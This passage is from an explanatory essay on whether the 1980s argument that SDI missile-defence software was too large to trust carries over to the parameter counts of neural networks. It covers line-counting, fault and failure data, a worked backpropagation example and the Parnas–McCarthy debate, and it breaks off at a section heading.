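# Program size as an argument against trusting software, and whether it carries over to neural network parameter counts

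## Lines of code, parameters and training

Program size is usually measured in lines of code, the text that programmers write. In the 1980s, the United States was planning a nuclear missile defence system whose control software would run to millions of lines. Some computer scientists argued that nobody could remove all the mistakes from so long a program, or have good reason to rely on it the first time it was used in earnest. Large neural networks, the systems behind today's chatbots, raise a similar-looking worry. They use billions of numbers, called parameters, which an automatic procedure called training has set and nobody has gone through one by one. Whether the old argument applies to these networks depends on what line counts and parameter counts each measure.

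The missile plan was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which President Ronald Reagan launched in a televised address on 23 March 1983. The United States had until then relied on deterrence, the threat to strike back. In *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, Reagan (1983) acknowledged that deterrence had worked for more than three decades, but asked scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The US State Department's historical summary, *Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), 1983*, describes a system that would automatically find and destroy large numbers of missiles, from launch to final approach, partly with lasers in space that did not yet exist. Battle-management software would have connected the sensors and weapons. The computer scientist David Parnas listed its tasks in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), just after resigning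 from the programme's panel on computing. The software had to warn of an attack, work out where it came from and where it was heading, track the missiles, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets, steer those weapons, and judge after each shot whether it had hit. It would have had about half an hour to do all this, and the only realistic test would have been a full nuclear attack. According to *Primary Sources*, a history teaching page hosted at George Mason University, the United States had spent more than $60 billion on SDI by the end of the century without producing an operable system.

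*SDI* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress, gives figures that show what missile-defence software would have to do. A missile's engines burn for a few minutes at most. Its warheads then coast through space for about 20 minutes, possibly among hundreds of thousands of decoys, and fall through the atmosphere in the last 30 to 60 seconds. An interceptor flying at 8 kilometres a second needs 250 seconds to cover 2,000 kilometres, and in that time the warhead moves 1,750 kilometres. So the software would have to combine data from several satellites to predict each target's position about four minutes ahead, and keep correcting the prediction after the interceptor's launch. At that pace, people could do little more than authorise the release of weapons and perhaps switch between strategies prepared in advance.

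### Source code and its length

Programmers write software as text, in a language such as Fortran, Ada or C. This text is the source code. A computer cannot execute it directly: each model of computer has its own repertoire of machine instructions, elementary operations such as adding two numbers or jumping to another point in the program, and a translating program called a compiler turns the source code into a sequence of them. One line of source may become many machine instructions or only a few. The Office of Technology Assessment offers three sizes for scale. A program to add up a list of numbers may need ten instructions or fewer, a word processor might take 10,000 lines of source code, and the Navy's AEGIS ship-combat software ran to about 2 million instructions. (The second figure counts lines and the other two count instructions, so they do not compare directly.)

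Even with one language and one task, the number of lines depends on who writes them and who counts. Take a fragment that decides whether a year has a 29 February. In C it can be a single line:

```
leap = (year % 4 == 0);
```

The sign % gives the remainder after a division, so the line sets `leap` to 1, meaning yes, if four divides the year exactly, and to 0 otherwise. Another programmer might write this:

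```
/* every fourth year is a leap year */
if (year % 4 == 0)
{
    leap = 1;
}
else
{
    leap = 0;
}
```

The two fragments behave identically. The second has nine lines, eight without the comment, and four without the comment or the lines that hold only a brace. Counting statements instead of lines gives three, the `if` and the two assignments.

*Software Size Measurement* (1992), a manual from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), separates physical lines from logical statements and provides a checklist of nine attributes on which two honest counts can differ. For example, a count may or may not include code generated by a tool, code copied from an earlier product, code that never runs, or test programs that the customer never receives. According to the SEI, readers without such a checklist can easily misunderstand a bare report of "163,000 source code instructions"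 by a factor of three or more. The Apache OpenOffice Wiki's *Architecture/Source Code Inventory/Count Details* counts a snippet under several rules so that the project's developers would mean the same thing by "lines of code".

According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the language, the computer and the programmer's skill all affect a program's length. Length is also a poor guide to difficulty, because a large program can be simple and a small one very complex. In 1988 the office knew of no standard way to measure complexity. Line counts can show whether one program is twice as large as another only if the same people counted both by the same rules, but a program of ten million lines is much larger than one of ten thousand under any rules.

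### Faults, failures and trust

Both leap-year fragments wrongly treat 2100 as a leap year. Century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. A mistake like this in a program's text is a fault, or "bug". A failure is wrong behaviour when the program runs, and it requires both a fault and an input that triggers it. The fragments give the right answer for every year from 1901 to 2099, including 2000. If a hotel uses one of them in its booking system until 2040, the fault will be there the whole time but never cause a failure.

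*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) calls such a fault dormant until it has an effect, and active once it does. An active fault produces an error, which is a wrong state inside the system that may or may not reach the outside. The Office of Technology Assessment instead uses "error" for the mistake in the program's text. Software does not wear out as a light bulb does. A fresh copy of the booking system would go wrong on the same date in the same way.

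A program is correct if it does exactly what its specification says it should do, but the specification itself may be wrong. If the hotel's specification had said that every fourth year is a leap year, the fragments would be correct and the bookings for 2100 would still go wrong. Avižienis and colleagues count that as a failure too, because a specification that misdescribes the system's purpose can cause a service to fail.

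The Office of Technology Assessment reports a suggested definition of trustworthiness as confidence that the probability of a catastrophic flaw is acceptably low. For missile defence, it took "catastrophic" to mean a drop to a tenth or less of the expected performance, such as a system built to destroy 10,000 warheads stopping 1,000 or fewer. It admits that this threshold is arbitrary. By this definition, a trustworthy system may contain many faults, provided somebody has good grounds, before the system goes into use, for thinking that none of them leads to disaster. A missile defence that would have worked, but that nobody had sufficient reason to believe in, would not have been trustworthy.

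### A network with nine parameters

A neural network also turns inputs into outputs, but networks differ from one another mostly in a set of numbers. A network is built from units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and one further number, the bias, and passes the total through a fixed curve. A common curve in small examples is the sigmoid, s(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any total z into a number between 0 and 1. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, though people often call all of them "weights".

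A very small network might have two inputs that feed two hidden units, which feed one output unit. Each of the three units has two weights and a bias, so the network has nine parameters.

Suppose the network should compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of the two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A C programmer would write `out = (a != b);`. Training a network for the task means collecting examples (here only four are possible), giving the nine parameters starting values, and repeating a small correction many times. Schiendorfer (2020), in *a worked example of backprop*, divides the correction into four steps. The computer calculates the output from the inputs and the current weights, compares it with the target using a formula called the loss function, calculates how the loss depends on each weight, and shifts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss.

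One such correction is short enough to do by hand. The starting values below come from *Numerical walkthrough*, an online exercise with the same layout, in which the biases begin at zero. The inputs are 1 and 0, and the target is 1.

The first hidden unit receives 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0 = 0.1, and s(0.1) = 0.525. The second receives 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0 = 0.2, and s(0.2) = 0.550. The output unit receives 0.5 × 0.525 + 0.6 × 0.550 + 0 = 0.592, so the network's answer is s(0.592) = 0.644. The loss for a target of 1 is the negative logarithm of the answer, which is 0.440 here and would be zero if the answer were 1.

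The gradient gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss rises if that parameter increases slightly while the other eight are held fixed. It is calculated backwards from the output, hence the name backpropagation. With this loss and this curve, the rate at the output unit is the answer minus the target, 0.644 − 1 = −0.356, which is also the gradient for that unit's bias. The gradient for each weight leading into the output unit is −0.356 times the number that came in through that weight, so the first is −0.356 × 0.525 = −0.187. The rate at a hidden unit is −0.356 times the weight connecting it to the output, times the slope of the curve at that unit. For the first hidden unit, this is −0.356 × 0.5 × 0.249 = −0.044. Training then subtracts each parameter's gradient, multiplied by a step size, from that parameter. A step size of 1 gives the following values.

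| Parameter | Before | Gradient | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input to first hidden unit | 0.1 | −0.044 | 0.144 |
| Second input to first hidden unit | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Bias of first hidden unit | 0 | −0.044 | 0.044 |
| First input to second hidden unit | 0.2 | −0.053 | 0.253 |
| Second input to second hidden unit | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Bias of second hidden unit | 0 | −0.053 | 0.053 |
| First hidden unit to output | 0.5 | −0.187 | 0.687 |
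| Second hidden unit to output | 0.6 | −0.196 | 0.796 |
| Bias of output unit | 0 | −0.356 | 0.356 |

With the new values, the output for the same inputs rose from 0.644 to 0.767, closer to the target of 1. The two weights on the second input did not change, because that input was 0 and they did not affect the output. The step also made the result worse for the inputs 1 and 1, where the target is 0 and the output rose from 0.665 to 0.788. Corrections on that example will pull some of the same parameters back, and the nine values tend to settle into a compromise that works for all four cases only after many rounds. From some starting values, a network this small can get stuck before that.

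Training involves code, data and parameters. The training code is the program that carries out the four steps. People write it and can count its lines, and it can contain ordinary programming faults. For example, if a programmer added the gradient instead of subtracting it, the answer of 0.644 would drift towards 0. The training data are the examples with their targets. The code produces the parameters from the data and the starting values, and the finished network needs the parameters and the first of the four steps to run.

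The training code, the training data and the parameters need not grow together. Widening the hidden layer from 2 units to 1,000 changes one number in the code and nothing in the data, but it raises the parameter count from 9 to 4,001. The terms used for software faults are also hard to apply to a network. After the training step above, the network outputs 0.788 for the inputs 1 and 1, which is plainly wrong, so it has failed. But the training code has no mistake in it, and nobody chose 0.687 as the weight from the first hidden unit to the output, so that value can't be called a programmer's mistake either.

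Lines of code and parameters are different units, but programs and neural networks can both be measured by description length, the number of bits in the shortest available encoding of an object. A string that repeats 01 five hundred times can be described by that short instruction. A record of a thousand coin tosses, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, almost certainly has no pattern that would shorten it, so it needs about a thousand bits.

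The missile defence software would have had millions of lines of code written by people, while a large neural network has billions of parameters set by training. If size alone was a good reason to distrust the software, is it also a reason to distrust the network?

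## The size argument against missile defence software, 1985 to 1988

How far the case against the missile defence software rested on its size depends on which critic one reads. Most of the public debate took place in 1985. *Science* magazine gave a page to the programme in April, and in June Jon Jacky published an article about its software in *The Atlantic*. Jacky, in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, a collection of writings from those years, believes this was the first piece in a popular publication to explain that software would be a serious problem for SDI. Parnas resigned from the programme's computing panel at the end of the same month. The argument that most readers met in the press was short, and it goes roughly like this:

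1. The battle-management software would run to millions of lines of code, perhaps 100 million.
2. Programmers cannot write that many lines without leaving faults in them.
3. A single fault in the wrong place could make the defence fail, or make it fire by mistake.
4. So nobody could trust the defence the first time it was needed.

These steps come from different people. *Star Wars*, a chapter on professional responsibility in the collection *A Computer Science Reader*, quotes the April article in *Science*, which put the requirement at up to 100 million lines of "error-free" code. In that *Science* article, Edward Wegman, head of mathematical sciences at the Office of Naval Research, worried that a few bad lines might set off a nuclear weapon or cause a miss. The second premise comes from Anthony Ralston. *Science* quoted him on 26 July, in a passage that McCarthy (1985) reproduces in *Statement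 on SDI*, as saying that software problems "doom it to failure" because nobody has any prospect of writing 10 million or 100 million correct lines in the foreseeable future.

### How large the software would have been

The lowest published estimate, 6 to 10 million instructions, comes from the Fletcher report, an October 1983 Defense Department study chaired by James Fletcher. Even that is three to five times the size of the Navy's AEGIS software. McCarthy (1985) cites the estimate in a letter of 31 July. John McCarthy was a Stanford professor, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, and the most outspoken academic defender of the programme's software.

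In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) found that estimates of the software's size ran from 2 to 30 times that of the largest existing systems. Barry Boehm, who had devised the most popular method of estimating software costs, told OTA that the estimates he knew could easily be wrong by a factor of three. OTA does not say which existing systems it meant, but it puts the larger Defense Department programs at up to 3 million lines. If those were the systems, the estimates ran from 6 to 90 million lines, nearly the whole range between the Fletcher and *Science* figures. Allowing for Boehm's factor of three at both ends widens that to between 2 and 270 million lines.

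All of these numbers are estimates for a program that nobody had designed. McCarthy (1985) makes this objection himself in *Computing for SDI*, in drafts from late July. The physical devices were still at the research stage, so the computing requirements were unknown, and 10 million was "as good or bad as any other" number. That seems right, and it is a reason not to rely on any particular figure. It is less useful as a defence of the programme, since it is also hard to have confidence in a project whose requirements are unknown.

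### A different argument for the same conclusion

Parnas also concluded that nobody could trust the software, but he got there by another route. His premises are spread over eight essays. Put together, they are approximately these:

1. A program has an enormous number of possible states, with no regular pattern to them, so engineers cannot show that it works by the methods they use for bridges or for computer hardware.
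2. Programs become reliable in practice because people use them under real conditions and repair what goes wrong.
3. Nobody could use the missile defence under real conditions before a nuclear attack, or repair it during one.
4. Experience of building similar systems helps a great deal, and nobody had built a similar system.
5. The enemy would choose the warheads, the decoys and the damage to the defence's own computers, so the designers could not know exactly what the software would have to do.
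6. So nobody could have good grounds, before the first use, for relying on it.

No line count appears anywhere in this list.

A program's state is all the values it is storing at a given moment. Parnas compares software with two other kinds of engineered product. One is the analog system, such as an amplifier, in which small changes in input produce correspondingly small changes in output. An engineer who has tested a beam under 10 tonnes and 11 tonnes knows fairly well how it will behave under 10.5. Software gives no such assurance. The faulty leap-year test is right for 2096 and 2104 but wrong for 2100, and checking any number of nearby years would not reveal the error.

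Computer hardware is not continuous either and also has a great many states, but it is usually reliable. Parnas attributes this to hardware consisting of many copies of small parts. OTA cites a calculation by John Shore that trying every sum of two numbers on an eight-digit calculator, at one a second, would take about 1.3 billion years. (With signs, each number can take 2 × 10⁸ values, which makes 4 × 10¹⁶ sums.) But if a circuit adds column by column, using eight copies of the same small part, each part receives only two digits and possibly a carry from the column before. That makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases, which someone could try in under four minutes at the same rate.

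Programmers can write a piece of code once and reuse it, so a long program consists mostly of parts that differ from one another. OTA quotes a similar observation by Frederick Brooks, who wrote a well-known book on managing large software projects, that hardly anything else people build is as complex for its size, since every part of a program differs from the rest. Parnas agreed that it helps to divide a program into modules small enough for a person to analyse completely. But the surprises then come from the interactions between modules, and a real system has many modules.

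Parnas supported the second premise with his experience from eight years of work on military aircraft software. Even minor changes required extensive tests on the ground and then in the air, and faults still turned up in battle. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter to make corrections, and debugging notes covered the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. He described programming as "a trial and error craft", in which managers release a program when the rate at which new errors are found has slowed to a level they accept, not when anyone knows the program is correct.

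The fourth premise also came from experience. In 1977 Parnas began rebuilding one of the Navy's real-time programs using the best academic methods, to show that the methods worked. The project was supposed to take two to four years and was still going in 1985. The methods reduced errors without eliminating them, and they worked best where the team had built something similar before. For instance, the team found it unexpectedly hard to design a clean boundary around the part of the program that models the shape of the earth, because nobody had done it before.

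Parnas thought size mattered. The last of six features he listed for the battle-management software was that it would join many sensors and weapons, most with large programs of their own, into something significantly larger than anyone had attempted. He added that difficulties had always grown with size, the number of parts that different people can change separately, and the number of connections between parts. But he ended that essay by saying the system's other features would make it harder than earlier ones "independent of size". In a 1987 letter to a computing magazine, which OTA quotes, he went further and said error statistics "do not matter". A low error rate does not show that a system will be effective when customers first use it.

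If somebody found a way to do the whole job in 50,000 lines, Ralston's objection would mostly go away, but Parnas's would mostly remain, because the software would still face an unknown enemy without a realistic test. Size does matter to Parnas's premise about irregular states, since a person can analyse a short enough program completely. But a short program would not fully answer him, because a program that meets its specification perfectly can still be wrong about the decoys.

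Bowyer (2002), in *"Star Wars" Revisited*, a teaching guide to the debate, points out that Parnas explicitly said his argument did not depend on the software's size. Bowyer thinks the unknown specification would be enough to support the argument alone. Popular accounts tended to merge Parnas's argument with the argument from size. An essay in The New Atlantis attributes to Parnas and others the view that a system of the necessary "size and complexity" would be paralysed by bugs, impossible to test and easy for an attacker to confuse. Of these three complaints, only the one about bugs has much to do with length. *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense* (Scientific American, December 1985) was more careful, stating in its summary line that developing "reliable" software for the purpose may be impossible.

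### Both sides expected faults

In December 1985 the Eastport Study Group, the panel that Parnas had left, published *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization* (1985). It concluded that engineers could develop the technology needed for the software within the next several years. It also said that the software "will contain errors" simply because of its size, as all systems of useful complexity do. In 1988 OTA reported that critics and supporters agreed about this. Both sides therefore accepted Ralston's premise, but they disagreed about whether the errors would lead to a catastrophic failure.

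The panel proposed choosing a design in which faults would matter less. It thought the software's feasibility depended much more on the layout of the whole defence than on programming methods. The contractors who briefed the panel had picked sensors and weapons first and treated battle management as an addition costing less than 5 per cent of the total. Several had followed the Fletcher report's model, in which every part of the system has all the information relevant to it, including a file that tracks every object in the sky.

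The panel preferred loosely connected battle groups of satellites, each of which would handle the targets within its range. It compared the problem with banking. A bank has to keep one consistent record, and the loss of even the smallest transaction makes the record wrong. A missile defence can put up with some inconsistency: if two groups shoot at the same warhead, they waste an interceptor. The panel estimated that tight coordination to prevent such waste would improve performance by only about 20 per cent, and thought the gain not worth the extra complexity. (OTA noted that nobody had made the analysis behind this figure available.)

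Loose coordination was also supposed to solve the testing problem. The panel observed that a nuclear missile force can't be tested at full scale either, yet planners trust it. If one missile has hit its target in 16 of 20 trials, they apply that rate to the whole force, since a malfunction in one missile does not generally cause a malfunction in another. A defence made of nearly independent groups would allow the same inference from small tests to the whole.

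Charles Seitz and the panel's chairman, Danny Cohen, presented this case at a public debate at MIT that year, against Parnas and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. In a summary that Bowyer admits is over-simplified, Parnas says "We can't test it" and Seitz replies "We can build it." The panel's written report is better because it includes an answer about testing. However, that answer holds only if the failures are independent, and there is good reason to doubt that they would be.

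Suppose that a defence has ten battle groups and each has a 20 per cent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that nine or more groups fail together is about 4 in a million. If all ten run the same program, and the failures come from a fault that the same kind of decoy triggers everywhere, that chance is 20 per cent. Losing nine groups out of ten is about what OTA counted as catastrophic. The Heritage Foundation, which defended the programme, argued that if one small part of a decentralised system failed, the rest would not fail with it. That is true when debris hits one satellite, but not when all the groups share a software fault.

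The Eastport panel had seen part of this difficulty. It recommended diverse designs, so that a mistake in one component would not recur in all of them, and experiments to find out whether separate teams of programmers tend to make the same mistakes. OTA also warned that groups that do not share their tracking data must each follow more objects and may have to tell warheads from decoys unaided, which makes each group's software more complex. Sharing even a little data requires nearly the same communication procedures as sharing a lot.

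Both sides used the space shuttle as an example. The Eastport panel said that famous errors in the shuttle's software had delayed launches, but that none had occurred in the critical code for ascent and descent. OTA described one delay, on an early launch attempt. Four identical computers ran the flight program, and a fifth ran a different program as a backup. The backup failed to synchronise with the others, and the countdown stopped 20 minutes before lift-off. A feature meant to protect against software failures had caused one, and the launch was delayed by a day. Parnas replied to the shuttle comparison at MIT that NASA can postpone a launch, but a president cannot call the Soviet Union to postpone a war.

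### The telephone network

McCarthy thought the critics were claiming an authority they did not have. He wrote in his August statement that no principle of computer science rules out people writing 10 million or 100 million correct lines, or any other number. He was right, and this is a fair reply to anyone who presents Ralston's forecast as a theorem. It does not answer Parnas's argument, which was about what anyone could have reason to believe before the first battle.

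McCarthy's second reply was to cite the program AT&T used to move the United States to electronic switching. According to the July letter, it had 50 million lines and 14,000 interconnections, against an estimated 4,500 for SDI, and it worked well from the moment it was introduced. The program's size is uncertain, because McCarthy's drafts from a few days earlier put it at about 10 million instructions. Since one figure counts lines and the other instructions, the gap is probably wider than the apparent factor of five. But the example did not depend on the exact number. Solomon Buchsbaum, an executive at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, also used it, telling the Senate that the telephone network was the most applicable precedent.

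To test the comparison, OTA listed characteristics that dependable software systems tend to have and checked three systems against the list: SDI, the telephone network, and SAFEGUARD, an earlier American missile defence that had never been used in battle.

| Characteristic | Telephone network | SAFEGUARD | SDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long use in practice, including misuse | Yes | No | No |
| Operating conditions known in advance | Yes | No | No |
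| Failures that cost little | Yes | No | No |
| Requirements that change little | Yes | Yes | No |
| Earlier systems that engineers understood well | Yes | Yes | No |

OTA also listed simple design and disciplined development, which it could not judge for SDI because the system had no design yet. It did not list size. Bowyer's guide has a similar table, which also omits size. It compares six systems on six properties that make a system hard to design and test, such as an intelligent adversary and a need for real-time response, and only SDI has all six.

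Telephone engineers know how many calls to expect at each hour, and they define the signals that callers can send. If a new switching system malfunctions, they put the old one back, and callers redial. Their systems had changed gradually over about a hundred years. SAFEGUARD's technology had developed over a shorter period, through several generations of anti-aircraft missiles that followed the M-9 gun director of the Second World War, which eventually stopped 90 per cent of the V-1 flying bombs it engaged. Shooting at missiles in their first few minutes of flight had no comparable history.

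Designers and maintainers of switching systems at Bell Laboratories also denied McCarthy's claim that the program simply worked. They wrote to Congress that new equipment "rarely performs reliably" when it first enters the network and that even the simplest software upgrade introduced serious errors. After extensive testing and simulation, they wrote, new software still arrived with about one undetected error per thousand lines.

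A network failure after the debate bears them out. On 15 January 1990, AT&T's long-distance network broke down for about nine hours. A switch reset itself, and the messages it sent on returning to service triggered a fault in neighbouring switches, which reset in turn and spread the problem. The fault was in recently installed software meant to help switches recover. The network's decentralised layout did not protect it because the switches, though separate machines in different cities, ran the same program.

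The telephone network's longer record is much better. Richard Kuhn, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, studied the outages telephone companies reported from 1992 to 1994. Software faults caused about 14 per cent of them, and only about 2 per cent of the service time customers lost. Kuhn credited the network's built-in recovery features and a structure loose enough for staff to step in quickly. The telephone example therefore refutes the short argument in the press, because it shows that a program with many millions of lines and thousands of faults can deserve a great deal of trust. But the engineers earned that trust through years of use and repair, which Parnas had said would be missing from missile defence.

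McCarthy also suggested replacing actual use with simulated battles more stressful than a real attack, and with mathematical proofs for parts of the program. OTA thought simulation was useful for finding problems. But it objected that the normal way to check a simulator is to compare its predictions with events, and nobody could do that for a nuclear war against unknown countermeasures. It added that nobody would license a pilot who had only flown a simulator. Brooks believed that engineers could build the system, but he had also written that the first version of a large system is usually barely usable, and that managers should plan to throw it away. The Eastport panel quoted this advice with approval and recommended several prototypes. For missile defence, the advice helps only if a simulated war is good enough to show what is wrong with the version to be thrown away.

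### Larger than anything before

Size mattered to OTA because larger software projects face new kinds of problems. Jim Horning, a computer scientist whom the Eastport panel had consulted, conjectured in 1985 that with every tenfold growth in software size "a new set of problems seems to dominate". OTA's account of how projects keep track of changes illustrates this. In a very small project, one person can remember them all. A somewhat larger team can keep track by talking. Beyond that, people need written lists of revisions, and the largest projects have formal boards that must approve each change. These boards become a considerable burden themselves.

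If Horning was right, the consequences for SDI depended heavily on the estimated size of its software. Software twice the size of its largest predecessor would be less than a third of the way to the next set of problems on a logarithmic scale, while software 30 times the size would be about one and a half steps along. OTA concluded that unforeseen problems might well dominate the project. The conjecture rested on Horning's personal observations, though, and it concerns size relative to what people have already built. Only a few programs of 10 million instructions were in operation in 1985, according to McCarthy, but programs of that length are unremarkable today. This objection weakens as engineers gain experience with larger programs, while the objection that a missile defence lacks a realistic test does not weaken in the same way.

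OTA's overall judgement was closer to Parnas's than to McCarthy's. OTA gave less weight to the program's length than to the complexity of the problem and of the methods for solving it. It found no highly reliable way to show that the software would work when first used, and saw "a significant probability" of a catastrophic software failure in the first battle. But it accepted that a government whose purpose was to deter an attack might reasonably trust software that had passed every peacetime test. McCarthy had also noted that a deterrent need not be perfect. Some developers took the middle position that the attempt was worth making in phases if the government was prepared to abandon it.

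Even a successful test would not have settled the matter for good, because Soviet countermeasures would have forced changes to the software, and each round of changes would have required new tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses* makes the related argument that missile defences in general do not remain proven when engineers adapt them to a new context.

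Parnas stressed that missile defence software could not be tested in a real war and that an enemy would choose its inputs. These obstacles apply only to missile defence and a few similar systems. An argument from size would apply far more widely, but it has to explain why longer programs deserve less trust. Longer programs may contain more faults, and more faults may produce more failures. A larger system may also be too large for anyone to understand or to prove correct, as Parnas believed in 1985 that nearly all practical software was too large to prove correct. Any of these claims could be false while the others are true.

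## From lines of code to faults, and from faults to failures

The short argument against the missile defence software was that a program so long would contain faults, and that those faults would make it fail in battle. People have measured the quantities involved in each step, at least roughly, in other software.

A formula for the first step existed well before the missile debate. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) complained that people treat differences in size as mere differences of degree. A one-year-old crawls at about a mile an hour and a supersonic jet flies at a thousand, but watching children teaches us little about jets. He thought that studying short programs likewise teaches us little about long ones.

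Suppose that a program has N parts, that each part is correct with probability p, and that the correctness of one part has no bearing on the others. Two parts are then both correct with probability p × p, three with probability p × p × p, and the whole program with probability

P = p^N

If p is 0.999, so that programmers get one part in a thousand wrong, a program of 100 parts has a 90 per cent chance of being free of faults. With 1,000 parts the chance is 37 per cent, and with 10,000 parts it is about 1 in 22,000. For a program of 10,000 parts to have an even chance of being free of faults, programmers would have to get no more than about one part in 14,000 wrong.

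Dijkstra wrote that P would be "something like" p^N, and he was right to hedge, because the formula assumes that faults occur independently. Suppose that nine programs in ten are perfect and that the tenth has one wrong part in every hundred. The average part is still correct with probability 0.999, but a program now has a 90 per cent chance of being free of faults, however long it is. The example is unrealistic, but it shows that when faults cluster in the work of particular teams, a fault-free program is more likely than p^N.

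Dijkstra wanted programmers to structure large programs so that someone could demonstrate the correctness of each part, since testing from outside can serve only "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". The historian of computing who posts as egdaylight traces the exponent to the pessimistic assumption that any part of the program might interact with any other, which good structure was meant to prevent.

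P is the chance that a program has no faults at all, but a program can have faults and still be trustworthy. For a long program, the expected number of faults is more informative. It is the program's length multiplied by its fault density, and calculating it does not require assuming that faults occur independently. At one fault per thousand lines, the Bell Laboratories engineers' figure for new telephone software, the 10 million lines of missile software would have contained 10,000 faults. Reginald Adams, an Air Force captain, reports in *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates* that some analysts later raised the estimated length to more than 40 million lines, which would mean more than 40,000 faults.

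A repair can introduce a new fault, so on average each repair reduces the number of faults by less than one. Adams cites analysts who put the chance that a repair introduces a new error at between 5 and 50 per cent. If each repair removes one fault and adds, on average, a twentieth of a fault, programmers need about 10,500 repairs to clear 10,000 faults. If it adds half a fault, they need 20,000.

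### Faults found and faults left

A fault density may refer to the faults people have found in a program or to those that remain in it, and one can be high while the other is low. If testers find many faults in a program, it may have been badly written, or they may have tested it well.

McCall, Randall and colleagues (1987) gathered the largest collection of data from the time in *Methodology for Software Reliability Prediction*, a study for the Air Force's Rome Air Development Center. It covers 59 systems totalling more than 5 million lines, from radar control and flight software to business programs. Their fault density is the number of problems reported, mostly during testing, divided by the number of executable lines, so it counts only faults that were found. They also cite a general view that about 1 per cent of statements contain a fault when formal testing begins. At that rate, a program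 of 10 million lines would contain 100,000 faults, and testers would have to find nine in every ten to get down to one per thousand lines.

The distinction affects how to read Ware Myers's 1986 projection of roughly 6,000 errors in a million lines of missile defence software. That is six errors per thousand lines, which is close to the average of 9 problems reported in testing that McCall and colleagues found for both airborne and strategic systems, and six times the Bell Laboratories figure for errors that testing had missed. The 6,000 therefore look more like errors that developers would find before delivery than errors they would deliver, and quoting them as faults in the finished defence would probably overstate the problem.

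Studies disagree about whether the number of faults found in software predicts how many are left. Norman Fenton and Niclas Ohlsson studied two releases of a large commercial system module by module. According to Fenton and Neil's *Software metrics* (1999), almost all the faults that testers found before release were in modules that then showed almost no faults in operation. Fenton and Neil suggest that these modules had received the most testing, but they could not check because nobody had recorded the testing effort. Two later studies repeated the work. According to FORRT's *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, both instead support the view that the same modules tend to be faulty before and after release. Perhaps the results differ because some companies spread their testing more evenly than others. In any case,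 a count of faults found is weak evidence about how many are left unless one also knows how hard people looked.

### Whether longer programs are worse line for line

If fault density stays the same as programs grow, a program ten times as long has ten times as many faults. If density rises with length, the longer program has more than ten times as many, and the argument from size is stronger. The data mostly support constant density, though with enormous scatter.

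McCall and colleagues plotted reported problems per thousand lines against program size for 49 systems. Size accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation, and for less than a hundredth of 1 per cent when they left out the two largest systems. Programs of 10,000 to 50,000 lines averaged 7.4 problems per thousand lines, programs of 50,000 to 100,000 lines averaged 19.5, and longer ones averaged 8.8. Taking these data together with two earlier collections, they saw some tendency for large programs to have fewer problems per thousand lines, which they called counter-intuitive. They suggested that large projects might reuse more code and have more disciplined programmers.

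Other things affected fault density far more. The worst programs had 390 times as many reported faults per line as the best. A program of 10 million lines at the best density would have as many reported faults as one of about 26,000 lines at the worst. McCall and colleagues could explain only a little of this spread. For example, programs in assembly language, which is close to the machine's own instructions, had 1.3 to 1.4 times the density of programs in higher-level languages.

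The relation between module size and fault density within a system varies from one system to another. In a radar control program, modules of under 200 statements had 85 faults per thousand, and modules of over 3,000 statements had 4. In two other systems, a military training system and an emergency information system for a nuclear power plant, the 15 pieces shorter than 200 lines had no reported faults, and the 29 longer pieces averaged 1.5 per thousand lines. This is only weak evidence in favour of small modules, because the 15 short pieces contain so little code that, at 1.5 faults per thousand lines, one would expect no more than three or four faults in all of them together.

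In 1984 Victor Basili and Barry Perricone reported a pattern like the radar program's, with fewer faults per line in larger Fortran modules. Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić (2013) point out in *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems* that only 10 of the 370 modules had more than 400 lines. The pattern could also arise even if larger modules were no better written. Suppose that every module has, on average, one fault in the way it connects to the others, plus two faults per thousand lines inside. A module of 100 lines then has 12 faults per thousand lines, and a module of 1,000 lines has 3, because the larger module spreads the same average number of connection faults over more lines.

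Fenton and Ohlsson found neither pattern. Their two releases had 140 and 246 modules and a total of 5,315 faults. Size weakly predicted the number of faults found before release, but it did not predict the number found afterwards or the fault density at either stage. Roughly 60 per cent of the faults found before release and 80 per cent of those found in operation were in 20 per cent of the modules, which did not contain most of the code. Galinac Grbac and colleagues repeated the analysis on five releases of a telephone switching product at Ericsson, each with between 1,523 and 5,369 faults. They also concluded that size is not a useful predictor of which modules will be faulty, and that fault densities are of the same order of magnitude across releases and settings.

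Programmers have proposed many measures of complexity that might predict faults better than length, such as the number of points where a program can take different paths. *Retrospective* (2025), a look back at research on predicting defects, quotes an older finding that for a large class of software these measures are "no more than a proxy" for lines of code, which often predict better. It adds that models trained on many such measures together have beaten the earlier baselines. A program's history may predict faults better than its text does. In one large system, the number of times programmers had changed a piece of code predicted its faults better than its length did, and a module a year older than an otherwise similar one had roughly a third fewer faults.

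Organisations can also reduce fault density as their programs grow. Over eight years, IBM's large operating systems nearly doubled in size while the number of reported defects fell by almost 20 per cent. Ralston's premise still holds, because no density in these collections is low enough to make it reasonable to expect 10 million lines without a fault. The evidence gives much less reason to think that long programs have more faults per line. But the largest program for which McCall and colleagues had a count of source lines had about 1.7 million, so their data cannot rule out new kinds of trouble at 10 million, such as those Horning expected.

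### How often a fault causes a failure

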